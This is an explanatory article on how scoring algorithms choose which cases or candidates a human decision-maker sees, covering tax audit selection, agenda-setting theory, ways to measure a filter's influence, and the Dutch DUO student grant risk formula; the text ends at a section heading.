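# Algorithmic flagging, shortlisting and ranking in human decisions

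## How an algorithm chooses what a decision-maker sees

Organisations often let a person make a decision but use a computer program to choose what that person sees. A benefits officer investigates the claims that a program has marked as suspicious. A recruiter picks interviewees from a list that software has cut from several thousand names to thirty, and a traveller books a hotel from the first page of search results. Each of them makes the final decision, but only about the cases or options that the program has shown them.

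Tax auditing in the United States is an old example. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives far more returns than its staff could examine, so a program known as the discriminant function, or DIF, scores individual returns for "audit potential". GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains this as the likelihood that an audit will find errors and change the reported tax. The weights in the score come from random samples of returns, according to GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*. An IRS manual chapter, *Classification and Case Building* (2006), describes the next steps at that time. The computer selected high-scoring returns, and an experienced examiner decided whether each one deserved an audit, which items to question and how. Most returns are never audited, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection*. The person who selects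 a return is usually not the person who audits it, so the auditor sees only returns that passed both the computer's selection and the examiner's screening.

The same parts are present wherever an algorithm selects cases for a person. The *pool* is everything that could have been considered, here all the returns. The *option set* is the part of the pool that the decision-maker sees. The *formal decider* is the person or body with official authority over the outcome. An *excluded case* is a member of the pool that no human examines because the algorithm did not select it. A score and a cut-off determine which cases move from the pool to the option set, and the cut-off often has little to do with the merits of any case. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns and has staff to look at 2,000. The cut-off is then the 2,000th highest score. Nobody has judged the return just below it to be sound,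 and someone would have examined that return if the office had a few more staff.

One can calculate how much the cut-off matters compared with the quality of the score. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the neediest share of a population but can screen only a limited share. They measure the system's value as the fraction of the neediest group whose predicted outcomes fall inside the screening cut-off. If the agency wants to find the poorest 5% and can screen only 1%, it will find at most a fifth of them, even with perfect predictions. In the simplest version of the model, incomes and prediction errors both follow a normal curve. Suppose the agency wants to find the poorest fifth, can screen a fifth of the population, and has a predictor that explains a quarter of the variation in income.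 It will then find about 44% of the target group. Improving the predictor until it explains 45% of the variation raises the rate to about 54%. Keeping the old predictor and screening two fifths of the population raises it to about 69%.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Before accounting for costs, extra screening capacity tends to help more than extra accuracy, except where a predictor explains almost nothing or almost everything. Their measure assumes that screening someone who is not in need does no harm, which is reasonable when screening leads to an offer of help but not when it means a fraud investigation.

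### Flags, shortlists, rankings and triage

A *flag* is a mark that selects a case for human attention, such as a fraud investigation. Without a flag, a case gets the default outcome and nobody reviews it. For example, the office accepts a tax return as filed or pays a grant. This usually benefits the people concerned, because they avoid the burden of being flagged, but any fraud among them goes undiscovered.

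A *shortlist* is a reduced set of candidates from which a person chooses. Unlike with flagging, people want to be selected for attention, and those left off are rejected without human consideration. The formal decision-maker may choose very carefully from a list of thirty names and still have no way of noticing that the best candidate was ranked thirty-first.

A *ranking* puts options in order without formally removing any. Decision-makers read low-ranked options later, perhaps after the interview slots are filled or the budget is spent. *Triage* sorts cases by urgency or risk to decide how soon, or how closely, people examine them. People still examine a case that the algorithm rates as low risk, but later or less closely, so a mistake by the algorithm leads to a delay or to an examiner missing something.

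These categories overlap, most importantly when a ranking works as a shortlist. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a general framework for software that determines what data a human user sees, and its examples include the first screening of CVs. It defines a filter as a tool that returns only the alternatives that meet a condition, and a sort as a tool that returns all of them in a new order. A sort has the same effect as a filter if the user stops reading partway through. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 CVs in order of score, wants five people to interview, and stops on finding the fifth at CV number 32. The recruiter never sees the remaining 168 CVs, just as if a filter had returned only the top 32.

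Nobody set the cut-off at 32. It resulted from the quality of the CVs near the top, the recruiter's standards and perhaps the time of day. Unlike applicants removed by a filter, those below the cut-off are still in the system, and a more patient reader could reach them. The drawback is that, unlike a filter's threshold, this cut-off doesn't appear in the software's settings, so an employer can truthfully report that the algorithm rejected no one. Whether a ranking works as a filter therefore depends on how far people read, which has to be found by observing them.

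### Selecting and advising

Choosing which cases a person sees differs from giving advice on a case they already have open. An admissions officer who reads an application with a predicted score beside it can compare the score with the essay and grades and decide that the score is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied this setting at a selective US institution. A recruiter who receives a shortlist of thirty names has no file for the thirty-first candidate, and so cannot judge whether the algorithm was wrong to leave that candidate out.

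Many systems both select cases and suggest what to conclude about them. A flag on a benefit claim selects the claim for investigation and signals that something is probably wrong with it. A ranking suggests that the first item is the best. When an investigator finds fraud in a flagged file, the selection and the suggestion may both have contributed, and it is impossible to tell from the file alone how much each did.

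An algorithm can also select what a decision-maker sees within a single case. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that reads every feature of a case and shows a busy decision-maker only some of them. Sophisticated decision-makers in the model take into account that the algorithm picked these features and left out others, while naive ones take the visible features at face value. Highlighting that is optimal for sophisticated decision-makers is fragile and often infeasible to compute. A count of files opened would miss this kind of selection, because the decision-maker has formally "seen" the case. The model assumes that the algorithm's designer and the decision-maker want the same thing, but the choice of what to show still matters because the decision-maker cannot look at everything.

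### Control of the options as power

In the 1960s, political scientists asked what it means to control a decision in city politics without making it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, complained that their colleagues looked for power only where somebody made a decision. A council may vote freely on every item before it while a matter that would embarrass a powerful interest never reaches the agenda. A researcher who studied the council's votes would not detect this. Bachrach and Baratz called it "nondecision-making", the practice of "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues", and had argued in 1962 that it amounts to a second "face" of power.

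Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions had never become a usable tool of analysis and that it conflated issues somebody had covertly kept off the agenda with issues that stayed off because of general institutional bias. The objection is serious for city politics, where nobody can list the issues that never arose. It has less force against a scoring system, because the excluded cases have names and scores, and a researcher with access to the data can examine them. It is still difficult to tell deliberate exclusion from general bias, though, and an algorithm trained on past decisions may well make this harder.

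Romer and Rosenthal (1978) gave a more exact account in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Suppose that this is the current level of 20, that the deciding voter would ideally spend 50, and that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She would be as unhappy with 80 as with 20, since each is 30 away from her ideal. An official who wants as much spending as possible can therefore propose anything just under 80, and she will vote for it. She votes freely and knows what she is doing, but the result is still almost 30 above the 50 that open competition between proposals would have produced.

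How far the setter can go depends largely on the fall-back. Under the same assumptions, a fall-back of 40 limits the setter to just under 60, while a fall-back of zero allows almost 100. Once the fall-back reaches 50, no increase can pass. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, and if it is bad enough, they will approve one even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper bridge. They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, where the fall-back budget was tied to each district's spending in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that happened to spend little that year should have larger school budgets decades later.

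The lesson applies fairly directly to a shortlist. A manager who dislikes all three candidates can reject them, but then the post stays empty or the search starts again. The worse these outcomes are for the manager, the weaker the candidates the manager will accept. A list of three gives the manager more choice than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but the manager still cannot hire anyone else without going outside the procedure.

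The order in which options are considered can affect a decision as much as leaving some out. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how a large flying club chose a fleet of aircraft. Discussion had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club had to decide by majority vote in one meeting. Plott and Levine were members with preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda, and the order of the votes steered the club's choice. They concluded that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision, within a range of circumstances whose limits they did not yet know.

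For example, suppose a club has three equal groups of members choosing among fleets A, B and C. One group prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two thirds of the club then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the chair puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The fleet that enters last wins, even though no member's preferences change.

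This works because the members vote for what they like in each round without looking ahead. Supporters of A who saw that a first-round win for A would end in C, their worst outcome, could vote for B and get B. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) summarizes the theoretical literature as giving the setter near-dictatorial influence over short-sighted voters and much less over strategic ones. But the article shows that this held for only one type of agenda, and that the setter's influence grows again when the other types that parliaments commonly use are allowed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stronger result. In its model, the setter makes one proposal after another, adapting each to the result of the last vote, and gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium even though the voters are strategic. The initial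 fall-back, which matters so much in a single vote, no longer protects them. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds, for instance, when the legislature is dividing up a budget.

### Where the comparison with an algorithm breaks down

The simplest claim in agenda theory is the one that best fits an algorithm. Whoever controls the set of options limits the outcome, even without deceiving anyone or having authority over the final choice. The rest of the theory fits less well. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) wrote that the model he had helped to build places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and that making a prediction requires specifying what the setter and the voters want, the rules, how far ahead voters look, and who knows what.

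The setter's preferences are difficult to map onto an algorithm. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools and wants more money for them. A program that scores tax returns need not have preferences. It uses data that people collected to compute a number for a target that people chose, and other people decide how many cases the staff will open. If there is a setter, it is these people, who may never have met. For example, a ministry picks the target, a contractor fits the model, and a budget office sets the number of caseworkers without thinking of it as a choice about who gets investigated.

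Peru's system for targeting welfare, SISFOH, has to turn household poverty into data and classes before anyone can decide who is eligible. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, whose research is described in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, argue that such systems can change both how a government decides who deserves support and how quickly it decides.

The model also differs from algorithmic selection in what each side knows. The setter knows the voters' preferences and pushes the proposal to the limit of what they will accept. An audit score includes no estimate of what the examiner will accept. A commercial ranking comes closer, because training on users' clicks teaches it to predict what people will choose. The voters know the fall-back and know they would like something else, while a caseworker may have no idea what the pool contained.

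Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition of power requires that two parties' values conflict and that one party complies because it fears a sanction. By that definition, an algorithm has no power over the official who uses it. An examiner working through flagged tax returns fears nothing from the scoring program and probably agrees with its purpose. The definition doesn't fit a job applicant whose CV nobody opens either, since she was given no choice and has not complied with anyone. "Power" in the looser sense of shaping outcomes still describes what happened to her, as long as we look for the people who set the target and the cut-off.

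People chose what decision-makers saw before there was any software. Clerks decided which letters reached the minister, recruiters skimmed a pile of CVs and passed on ten, and readers of alphabetical lists reached Abbott before Young. People still select some tax returns alongside the DIF score. The IRS takes returns referred by other government agencies, and GAO found that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed did not always require anyone to review examiners' screening decisions. If an algorithm were removed, a person, a rule or chance would usually narrow the pool instead, and an official would rarely see all of it. Researchers can measure an algorithm's influence in several ways, but the result depends on which of these alternatives they compare it with.

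## Ways to measure the influence of a selection

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. An algorithm scores the applications and shortlists the ten highest scorers, and a manager reads those ten and hires one person. The algorithm's influence on this hire ranges from 0% to 99%, depending on the measure. The results vary partly because the measures capture different things and partly because the example does not yet specify what would have happened without the algorithm.

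### Exclusions and overrides

The *excluded share* is the proportion of the pool that was excluded, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. An employer can calculate it from two counts, and applicants can use it to see how likely a person was to read their application. It is a poor measure of the effect on who was hired, because there was only one job and at most one of the 990 would have got it under another procedure. It also depends on the size of the pool. If a careless advertisement attracts 9,000 more applications from unqualified people, the excluded share rises to 99.9%, even though the shortlist may contain the same ten names.

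The *override rate* is the share of algorithmic recommendations seen by a person that the person rejects. This definition doesn't suit shortlists, because a manager who hires one of ten recommended applicants has an override rate of 90% however much she trusts the algorithm. A more sensible version treats the top-ranked applicant as the recommendation and counts how often, over many vacancies, the manager hires somebody lower down. Suppose the algorithm shortlists ten of 1,000 applicants for each of 100 vacancies, and the manager hires a lower-ranked applicant for 60 of them. Her 60% override rate may make her seem independent of the algorithm, even though all 100 hires came from its shortlists. She could not consider the other 990 applicants for each vacancy, and her override rate could be the same whether the algorithm had left out the worst applicants or the best.

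Even where a person sees every case, the override rate does not measure influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. A scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge received it only in a random subset. The judge overrode the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was provided, and decided differently from it in 30.1% of the cases where it was not.

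The judge would have agreed with the system about 70% of the time without seeing it, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about three quarters. The agreement rate therefore can't be read as the share of decisions the system settled. A low override rate may just mean that the judge and the algorithm reached the same conclusion from the same criminal record. A high rate doesn't prove that the algorithm had no effect, since the judge might have disagreed with it even more often without seeing it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report frequent overrides and, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They argue that estimating the effect requires comparing judges who have the algorithm's advice with judges who do not.

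### Counting the narrowing in bits

*Selection share* measures how much of the narrowing each stage of a selection does. It counts narrowing in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. If an algorithm cuts 1,000 applicants to ten and a manager picks one of the ten, the algorithm contributes log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits and the manager log₂(10) ≈ 3.32, out of a total of log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97. The algorithm therefore does two thirds of the narrowing and the manager one third.

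The measure uses a logarithm because the effects of the stages multiply. If the algorithm keeps one applicant in a hundred and the manager keeps one in ten of those, one in a thousand is chosen, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Counting rejections instead would attribute 990 of the 999, or 99%, to the algorithm and give almost no weight to the manager's choice of one person from ten. In bits, each stage's share depends on the length of the shortlist. With 32 names the two stages contribute about equally, and with 100 names the manager does two thirds of the narrowing.

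The measure adapts an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure how strongly a mind, or any other process that pursues a goal, steers the world towards what it prefers. The calculation needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. The score is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If the manager gets her favourite among the 1,000 applicants, the result scores 9.97 bits. Her third choice scores 8.38 bits, and someone in the middle of her ordering scores one bit. Yudkowsky's post does not discuss shortlists, and the use of bits to divide a hiring decision between an algorithm and a manager is this reference's own.

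The adaptation keeps the counting but drops the preference ordering, so a program that draws ten names by lot also scores 6.64 bits. Under Yudkowsky's original measure, the lottery adds almost nothing, because it selects names without regard to any preference. The manager's favourite among ten random applicants ranks, on average, about 91st in her ordering of all 1,000. A hire at that rank scores about 3.5 bits, which is roughly what the manager's own choice from the ten contributes.

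The selection share measures how far each stage narrowed the field, not skill or bias, so a lottery's share is correctly as high as that of a carefully trained model. Both removed 990 people from consideration and left the manager with the same amount of choice. Testing whether the filter changed the hire would also show a large influence for the lottery, because it leaves the manager's favourite off the list 99 times in 100. A random filter can therefore strongly affect who gets the job while favouring no one in advance. The composition of a filter's lists shows whether it favours particular people. If 40% of the applicants are women, a lottery will put four women on the average list of ten. An algorithm whose lists average two women favours men, although it narrows the field by the same 6.64 bits as the lottery.

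A more damaging objection is that the measure depends on the size of the pool. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader complained that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. If 9,000 unqualified people join the pool for a shortlist, the algorithm's contribution rises from 6.64 bits to 9.97, and its share from 67% to 75%, even though any clerk would have removed the new applicants. Yudkowsky's version can avoid this because its baseline need not treat all outcomes as equally likely. If the unqualified applicants had no chance of the job to begin with, adding them doesn't change the result. For a shortlist, the practical equivalent is to count only applicants who meet the formal requirements, and to state this alongside the result.

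### Whether the manager would have hired someone else

*Outcome change* is the share of final outcomes that would differ under a *comparison procedure*, which is another way of selecting or ordering the cases. For a single vacancy, it is the probability that the manager would have hired a different person under that procedure. One comparison procedure is for the manager to read all 1,000 applications and hire her favourite.

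If the algorithm ranks the applicants exactly as she would, her favourite is at the top of the shortlist. She hires the same person with or without the filter, so the outcome change is zero. If the algorithm's ranking is unrelated to hers, her favourite is on the shortlist only ten times in 1,000, so the outcome change is 99%. The algorithm supplies 6.64 bits in both cases, so one can't infer from the amount of narrowing whether it changed the outcome.

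Real algorithms lie between the extremes, and the outcome change shrinks more slowly than one might expect as the algorithm's ranking becomes more like the manager's. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the manager's favourite misses the shortlist about 80% of the time. This drops to slightly more than half the time at a correlation of 0.7, and to about one time in seven at 0.9. A filter's scores can therefore match the manager's fairly well across all applicants, yet the filter can still usually exclude her first choice.

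A selection that changes who is hired doesn't necessarily lead to a worse hire. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of a driver, Alice, with three possible routes. The first is best for her, but one time in ten she mistakenly chooses the second. If a route planner shows her only the first and third, she always takes the best one. The outcome change is 10%, and every change is an improvement. The planner helps her by getting her preferences wrong, since she likes the second route better than the third.

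In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) examined a more general version, in which an algorithm shortlists some of the available items and a human picks one. Both make errors in ranking the items, and they succeed if the human picks the best one. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a shortlist of two gives a better chance of success than either would have alone. The advantage disappears if the algorithm's order influences the human too much. In the extreme case, where the human treats that order as the truth and adds errors of her own, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone.

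Measuring outcome change assumes that the manager would have made one particular hire without the selection, but her choices may not be consistent. If she read all 1,000 applications in March and again in April, she might choose the same person only 70% of the time. About 30% of hires would then change even though the procedure stayed the same. A researcher who finds an outcome change of 35% should first estimate how much of it the manager's inconsistency would produce on its own.

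The measure also counts a switch from the manager's first choice to her second as equal to a switch from her first to her 500th. That is fair enough for the applicant who loses the job, but not for the employer, who may care more about how far down the manager's ordering the filter pushes the hire. That distance depends heavily on the motives of whoever makes the list. *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers* (Barberà and Coelho, 2013) studies appointments in which one side draws up a list of names and the other side picks from it. Irish bishops, for instance, are chosen from lists of three, and judges of Chile's Supreme Court from lists of five. In the paper's simplest model, a single list-maker who knows the chooser's preferences can get a favourite chosen by listing that person with others whom the chooser likes even less.

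For c candidates and a list of k names, with the two sides' preferences unrelated, Barberà and Coelho derive the average rank of the winner:

- in the list-maker's ordering: (c + 1) / (c − k + 2)
- in the chooser's ordering: (c − k + 2) / 2

When the list-maker picks ten names from 1,000 candidates, the winner ranks 1.01 on average in the list-maker's order and is almost always the list-maker's favourite. In the manager's order, the winner ranks 496th on average, hardly better than a random draw from the whole pool. With a random list of ten, her choice would have ranked about 91st. The bits are again 6.64 for the list and 3.32 for the manager's choice.

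Measured in bits, a list of 32 names splits the narrowing equally between the list-maker and the chooser. If the list-maker is strategic, the list needs about 957 names for the two sides to do equally well, with each getting a winner it ranked about 22nd. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) describes a related procedure for choosing an arbitrator, proposed by De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight in 2014, in which one party lists just over half of the names and the other picks one of them. A hiring algorithm seldom models the particular manager who will read its list, so Barberà and Coelho's result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

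### The entropy measure of human responsibility

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, approached the problem from the human's side. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, asked how much of the variation in what a human and a machine do together comes from the human alone. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain one is about a result before learning it:

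H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the final action and p(z) the probability of each possible action. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once one knows everything the machine computed, written Y. The human's responsibility is the ratio of the two:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The ratio is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of that output. It averages over many decisions, so it cannot apportion responsibility for a single one.

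In the hiring example, suppose that over many rounds every applicant is equally likely to win before the algorithm runs. H(Z) is then 9.97 bits. If the manager's preferences are unrelated to the algorithm's, knowing the shortlist leaves ten equally likely winners, so H(Z|Y) is 3.32 bits and her responsibility is 33%, the same as her selection share. If she instead hires the top-ranked applicant half of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, H(Z|Y) falls to 2.58 bits and her responsibility to 26%. If she always hires the top-ranked applicant, both fall to zero.

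When the two rankings are identical, the manager always hires the applicant at the top, so her responsibility is zero under the entropy measure. The algorithm's outcome change is also zero, because she would have hired the same person without it. Both figures can be zero because the entropy measure captures only the human's *unique* contribution, and here neither the manager nor the algorithm made a difference that the other would not have made alone. It would therefore be wrong to subtract her 0% from 100% and hold the algorithm solely responsible.

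A related weakness is that the formula can't distinguish influence from agreement when it is applied to observed decisions. In the Dane County data, it gives the judge a responsibility of about 83% for cases in which the judge saw the recommendation and about 91% for cases in which the judge did not. The true figure for the second group must be 100%. The missing 9% arises because the judge and the scoring system both responded to facts such as a long criminal record, so one can partly predict the judge's decisions from recommendations the judge never saw. The formula also counts random variation as human responsibility, so a manager who picked from the ten names by rolling a die would get the full 33%.

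Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model requires probabilities that are known and stable over time. Their worked example, a weapon that needs a human's authorisation to fire, also assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. In that example, once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, human responsibility drops below 20% and the operator has very little effect on which shots the weapon fires, despite being able to veto every one.

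*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility participants actually took and how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had an excellent system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. Participants could see every item, though, so the experiments did not test what happens when the system decides which items a person sees.

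### Choosing the comparison procedure

The outcome change of 0% or 99% came from comparing the algorithm with a manager who reads everything. Comparing it with other alternatives gives different figures. The calculations below assume that an alternative procedure would also produce ten names. For the recruiter and the second model, they also assume that every name on either list is equally likely to be the manager's favourite.

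| Comparison procedure | Assumption | Outcome change |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Manager and algorithm rank identically | 0% |
| No filter | Their rankings are unrelated | 99% |
| Ten names drawn by lot | Manager and algorithm rank identically | 99% |
| Ten names drawn by lot | Their rankings are unrelated | 99.5% |
| The recruiter who used to make the list | Six of the ten names are the same | 57% |
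| Another model | Nine of the ten names are the same | 18% |

Suppose a recruiter could send a manager either of two lists of ten candidates that share six names. The lists contain 14 different people, and the manager hires the same person from either list only if her favourite of the 14 is one of the six on both. If each of the 14 is equally likely to be her favourite, this happens 43% of the time. The choice of list therefore changes who gets the job 57% of the time, even though the lists share most of their names.

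If the question is whether the manager got the person she wanted, the natural standard is the choice she would make with no filter. That comparison is often unrealistic. At two minutes per application, reading the whole pool would take her 33 hours, and by the end she might choose worse than she would from a decent shortlist. Donahue and colleagues assume in their model that the human cannot consider every item. The comparison is more practical in a court, because a judge hears each case with or without a score.

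Comparing an algorithm's shortlist with a random one of the same length measures what the algorithm's scores add beyond shortening the list. If the algorithm always shortlists the applicant the manager would have chosen from the full pool, its outcome change is zero compared with no filter, because a manager with unlimited time would have chosen the same person anyway. Compared with a lottery, the outcome change is 99%, because a manager who read ten applications at random would almost always miss that person.

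An employer considering replacing its recruiters with software will want to compare the two. Since the recruiters also cut 1,000 names to ten, both supply 6.64 bits, and the switch changes only who is on the list, not the selection share. A small outcome change can still be a concern, because an algorithm trained on the recruiters' past choices may reproduce their prejudices along with their lists. The employer may also have no record of whom the recruiters would have picked from the new pool, and must then pay somebody to go through it again.

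The last comparison measures how arbitrary the result is. Developers could often have used slightly different data to build a second, equally accurate model. In the example, that model would have given the job to someone else in 18% of cases, and nobody could give the losing applicant a good reason for the difference. Lee and colleagues use the term "algorithmic sensitivity" for a related quantity, which is how much a decision changes when the decision-maker sees a more favourable rather than a less favourable score for the same person.

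### What a randomised trial can reveal

An employer could try to measure the algorithm's influence with an experiment. Suppose it randomly assigns 100 of 200 similar vacancies to the algorithm and the other 100 to its recruiters, and women get 40 of the jobs in each group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the best estimate is that the algorithm has no effect on the proportion of women hired.

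The algorithm may still have changed who was hired. Each vacancy went through only one of the two procedures, so nobody observed whom the manager would have hired under the other. Every vacancy might have gone to the same person under either procedure. Or all 40 vacancies filled by women might otherwise have gone to men, while 40 filled by men would have gone to women. The trial would produce the same totals in both cases.

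Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes an online experiment with two designs in which half of the users shown each design click on something. The new design may affect no one, or it may turn half of all users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers. More data can't show which is true, because it only makes the estimates of the two totals more precise and doesn't reveal how the same person would respond to each design. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) also notes that a single answer requires untestable assumptions.

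One can still calculate limits on the share of people who lose out through the change. If a share p₀ have a good outcome under the old procedure and p₁ under the new one, the share who lose out is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. If women fill 40% of vacancies in both groups, between 0% and 40% of vacancies could have switched from a woman to a man. The same number must have switched from a man to a woman, so up to 80% could have changed in total.

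Kallus shows that information about the individual cases narrows the range. Suppose that half of the vacancies are in a trade where women get 5% of the jobs under both procedures, and half are in one where they get 75%. At most 10% of vacancies in the first trade can have switched between men and women, and at most 50% in the second, so the overall maximum falls from 80% to 30%. These limits only cover switches between men and women, so they would not reveal whether the algorithm had replaced every hired woman with another woman.

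In the Dane County trial, for example, showing the judge the system's recommendation shifted decisions in both directions. It raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52% in cases where the system recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the system recommended release without a deposit. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of all cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. Leaving sampling error aside, the trial establishes only that the recommendation changed between about 5% and 51% of decisions.

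Researchers studying shortlists have an advantage over Kallus's online experimenters because they can run two filters on the same 1,000 applicants and see exactly how the two shortlists differ. They then need to find out only whom the manager would hire from each list. If the lists are identical, the choice of filter makes no difference. If two lists of ten share six names, the researchers can mix the 14 applicants together and ask the manager to rank them without telling her which list they came from. The person she ranks highest from each list is the one she would have hired from it. The method fails if her opinion of an applicant depends on who else is on the list, for instance if a good candidate looks better to her among nine weak ones.

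## Student grant checks in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than students who live at home. Some claim it improperly by registering at a friend's or relative's address while still living with their parents. Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays the grants, used a points formula between 2012 and 2023 to help decide whose address to visit. On 1 February 2014, 248,649 students were receiving the larger grant. DUO selected 3,179 of them for a check that year, about one in 78.

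In 2023 lawyers told Dutch journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO accused, so the figure could not show where the imbalance came from. DUO stopped using the formula that year and asked Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, to investigate. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing Bias", 2024) covers the process from students' first score to their last appeal. It also includes results for students whom DUO checked at random, so DUO's selection can be compared with a random one.

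### The points formula

The formula was:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 depends on the student's age and the distance between the student's and parents' postcodes. It ranges from 120 points for someone aged 15 to 18 in the parents' own postcode area to 5 for someone aged 25 or over who lives more than 50 km away.

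R3 checks the registration using the student's current age, the age at which the student first registered as living away, and the age at which the student moved to the current address. Older students who moved out young and have kept the same registered address since then get up to 30 extra points. For these students, R3 partly offsets the drop in R2 as they get older.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full tables of points. Eva, an invented student, is 23 and in the upper levels of vocational education. She moved in with her aunt at 18 and is still registered there, 1.5 km from her parents. The table shows her score and what it would be if one fact about her were different.

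| Student | Calculation | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1.1 × (65 + 15) | 88 | Very high (80 or more) |
| Eva, if she had moved to this address at 22 | 1.1 × (65 + 0) | 71.5 | High (60–79) |
| Eva, if she were at university | 0.8 × (65 + 15) | 64 | High (60–79) |
| Eva, if her aunt lived 30 km from her parents | 1.1 × (15 + 15) | 33 | Low (20–39) |

There were also "medium" and "very low" categories, and an "unknown" category for students with a score of zero, usually because DUO had no address for their parents.

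This was a simple rule with no machine learning, unlike the welfare models in the next section. Anyone with the tables could work out Eva's score on paper. DUO and its partners chose the criteria from experience, common sense and a search by hand for patterns in lists of students. They based the weights on a 2010 study of 934 students, but left no record of how they had picked those students. If investigators had mostly been looking near parents' homes, the study would have found most of its misuse there, and using the formula would then have led to more checks in the same places.

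### From the score to the home visit

DUO's computer scored every student who received the grant, and DUO divided the list by region. A member of staff then opened a regional file containing each student's score, name, sex, date of birth and address, and the parents' addresses. She first removed students whom DUO had decided not to investigate, such as couples, single parents and people living in student houses. DUO had exempted student houses after checking 366 residents in Groningen in 2013, because it found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties.

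She then worked through the remaining names, in principle from the highest score to the lowest, and picked students for a visit. She could depart from this order if a student's living situation seemed unusual, for instance if a young student was staying with relatives. Staff had written instructions to select students in the top three risk categories who had registered close to their parents, with a family with young children, or with elderly people they were not related to. Other grounds included a building not meant for housing, too little floor space per resident, and a journey to college of more than an hour and a half each way.

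The number of visits in each region depended on how many DUO had agreed with outside investigation agencies, so capacity set the cut-off, as with American tax returns. An investigator went to the address and reported back to DUO, which formally decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. DUO could demand the money back and impose a fine. The student could object to DUO and then appeal to a court.

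The formula therefore produced a ranking, and staff used it to decide which students to flag. The selection share is hard to state because it depends on how closely staff followed the ranking. Algorithm Audit found this difficult to reconstruct because DUO had no single protocol for this step. If staff had taken names from the top of each list, the formula would have done almost all of the narrowing. The figures from Holstege and colleagues imply that about 42,500 students were in the top two categories in 2014. If those categories are treated as a shortlist from which staff chose all 3,179 students, the formula contributed about 2.5 bits of narrowing and the staff about 3.7, although staff also chose some students from lower categories.

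### Compared with a random draw

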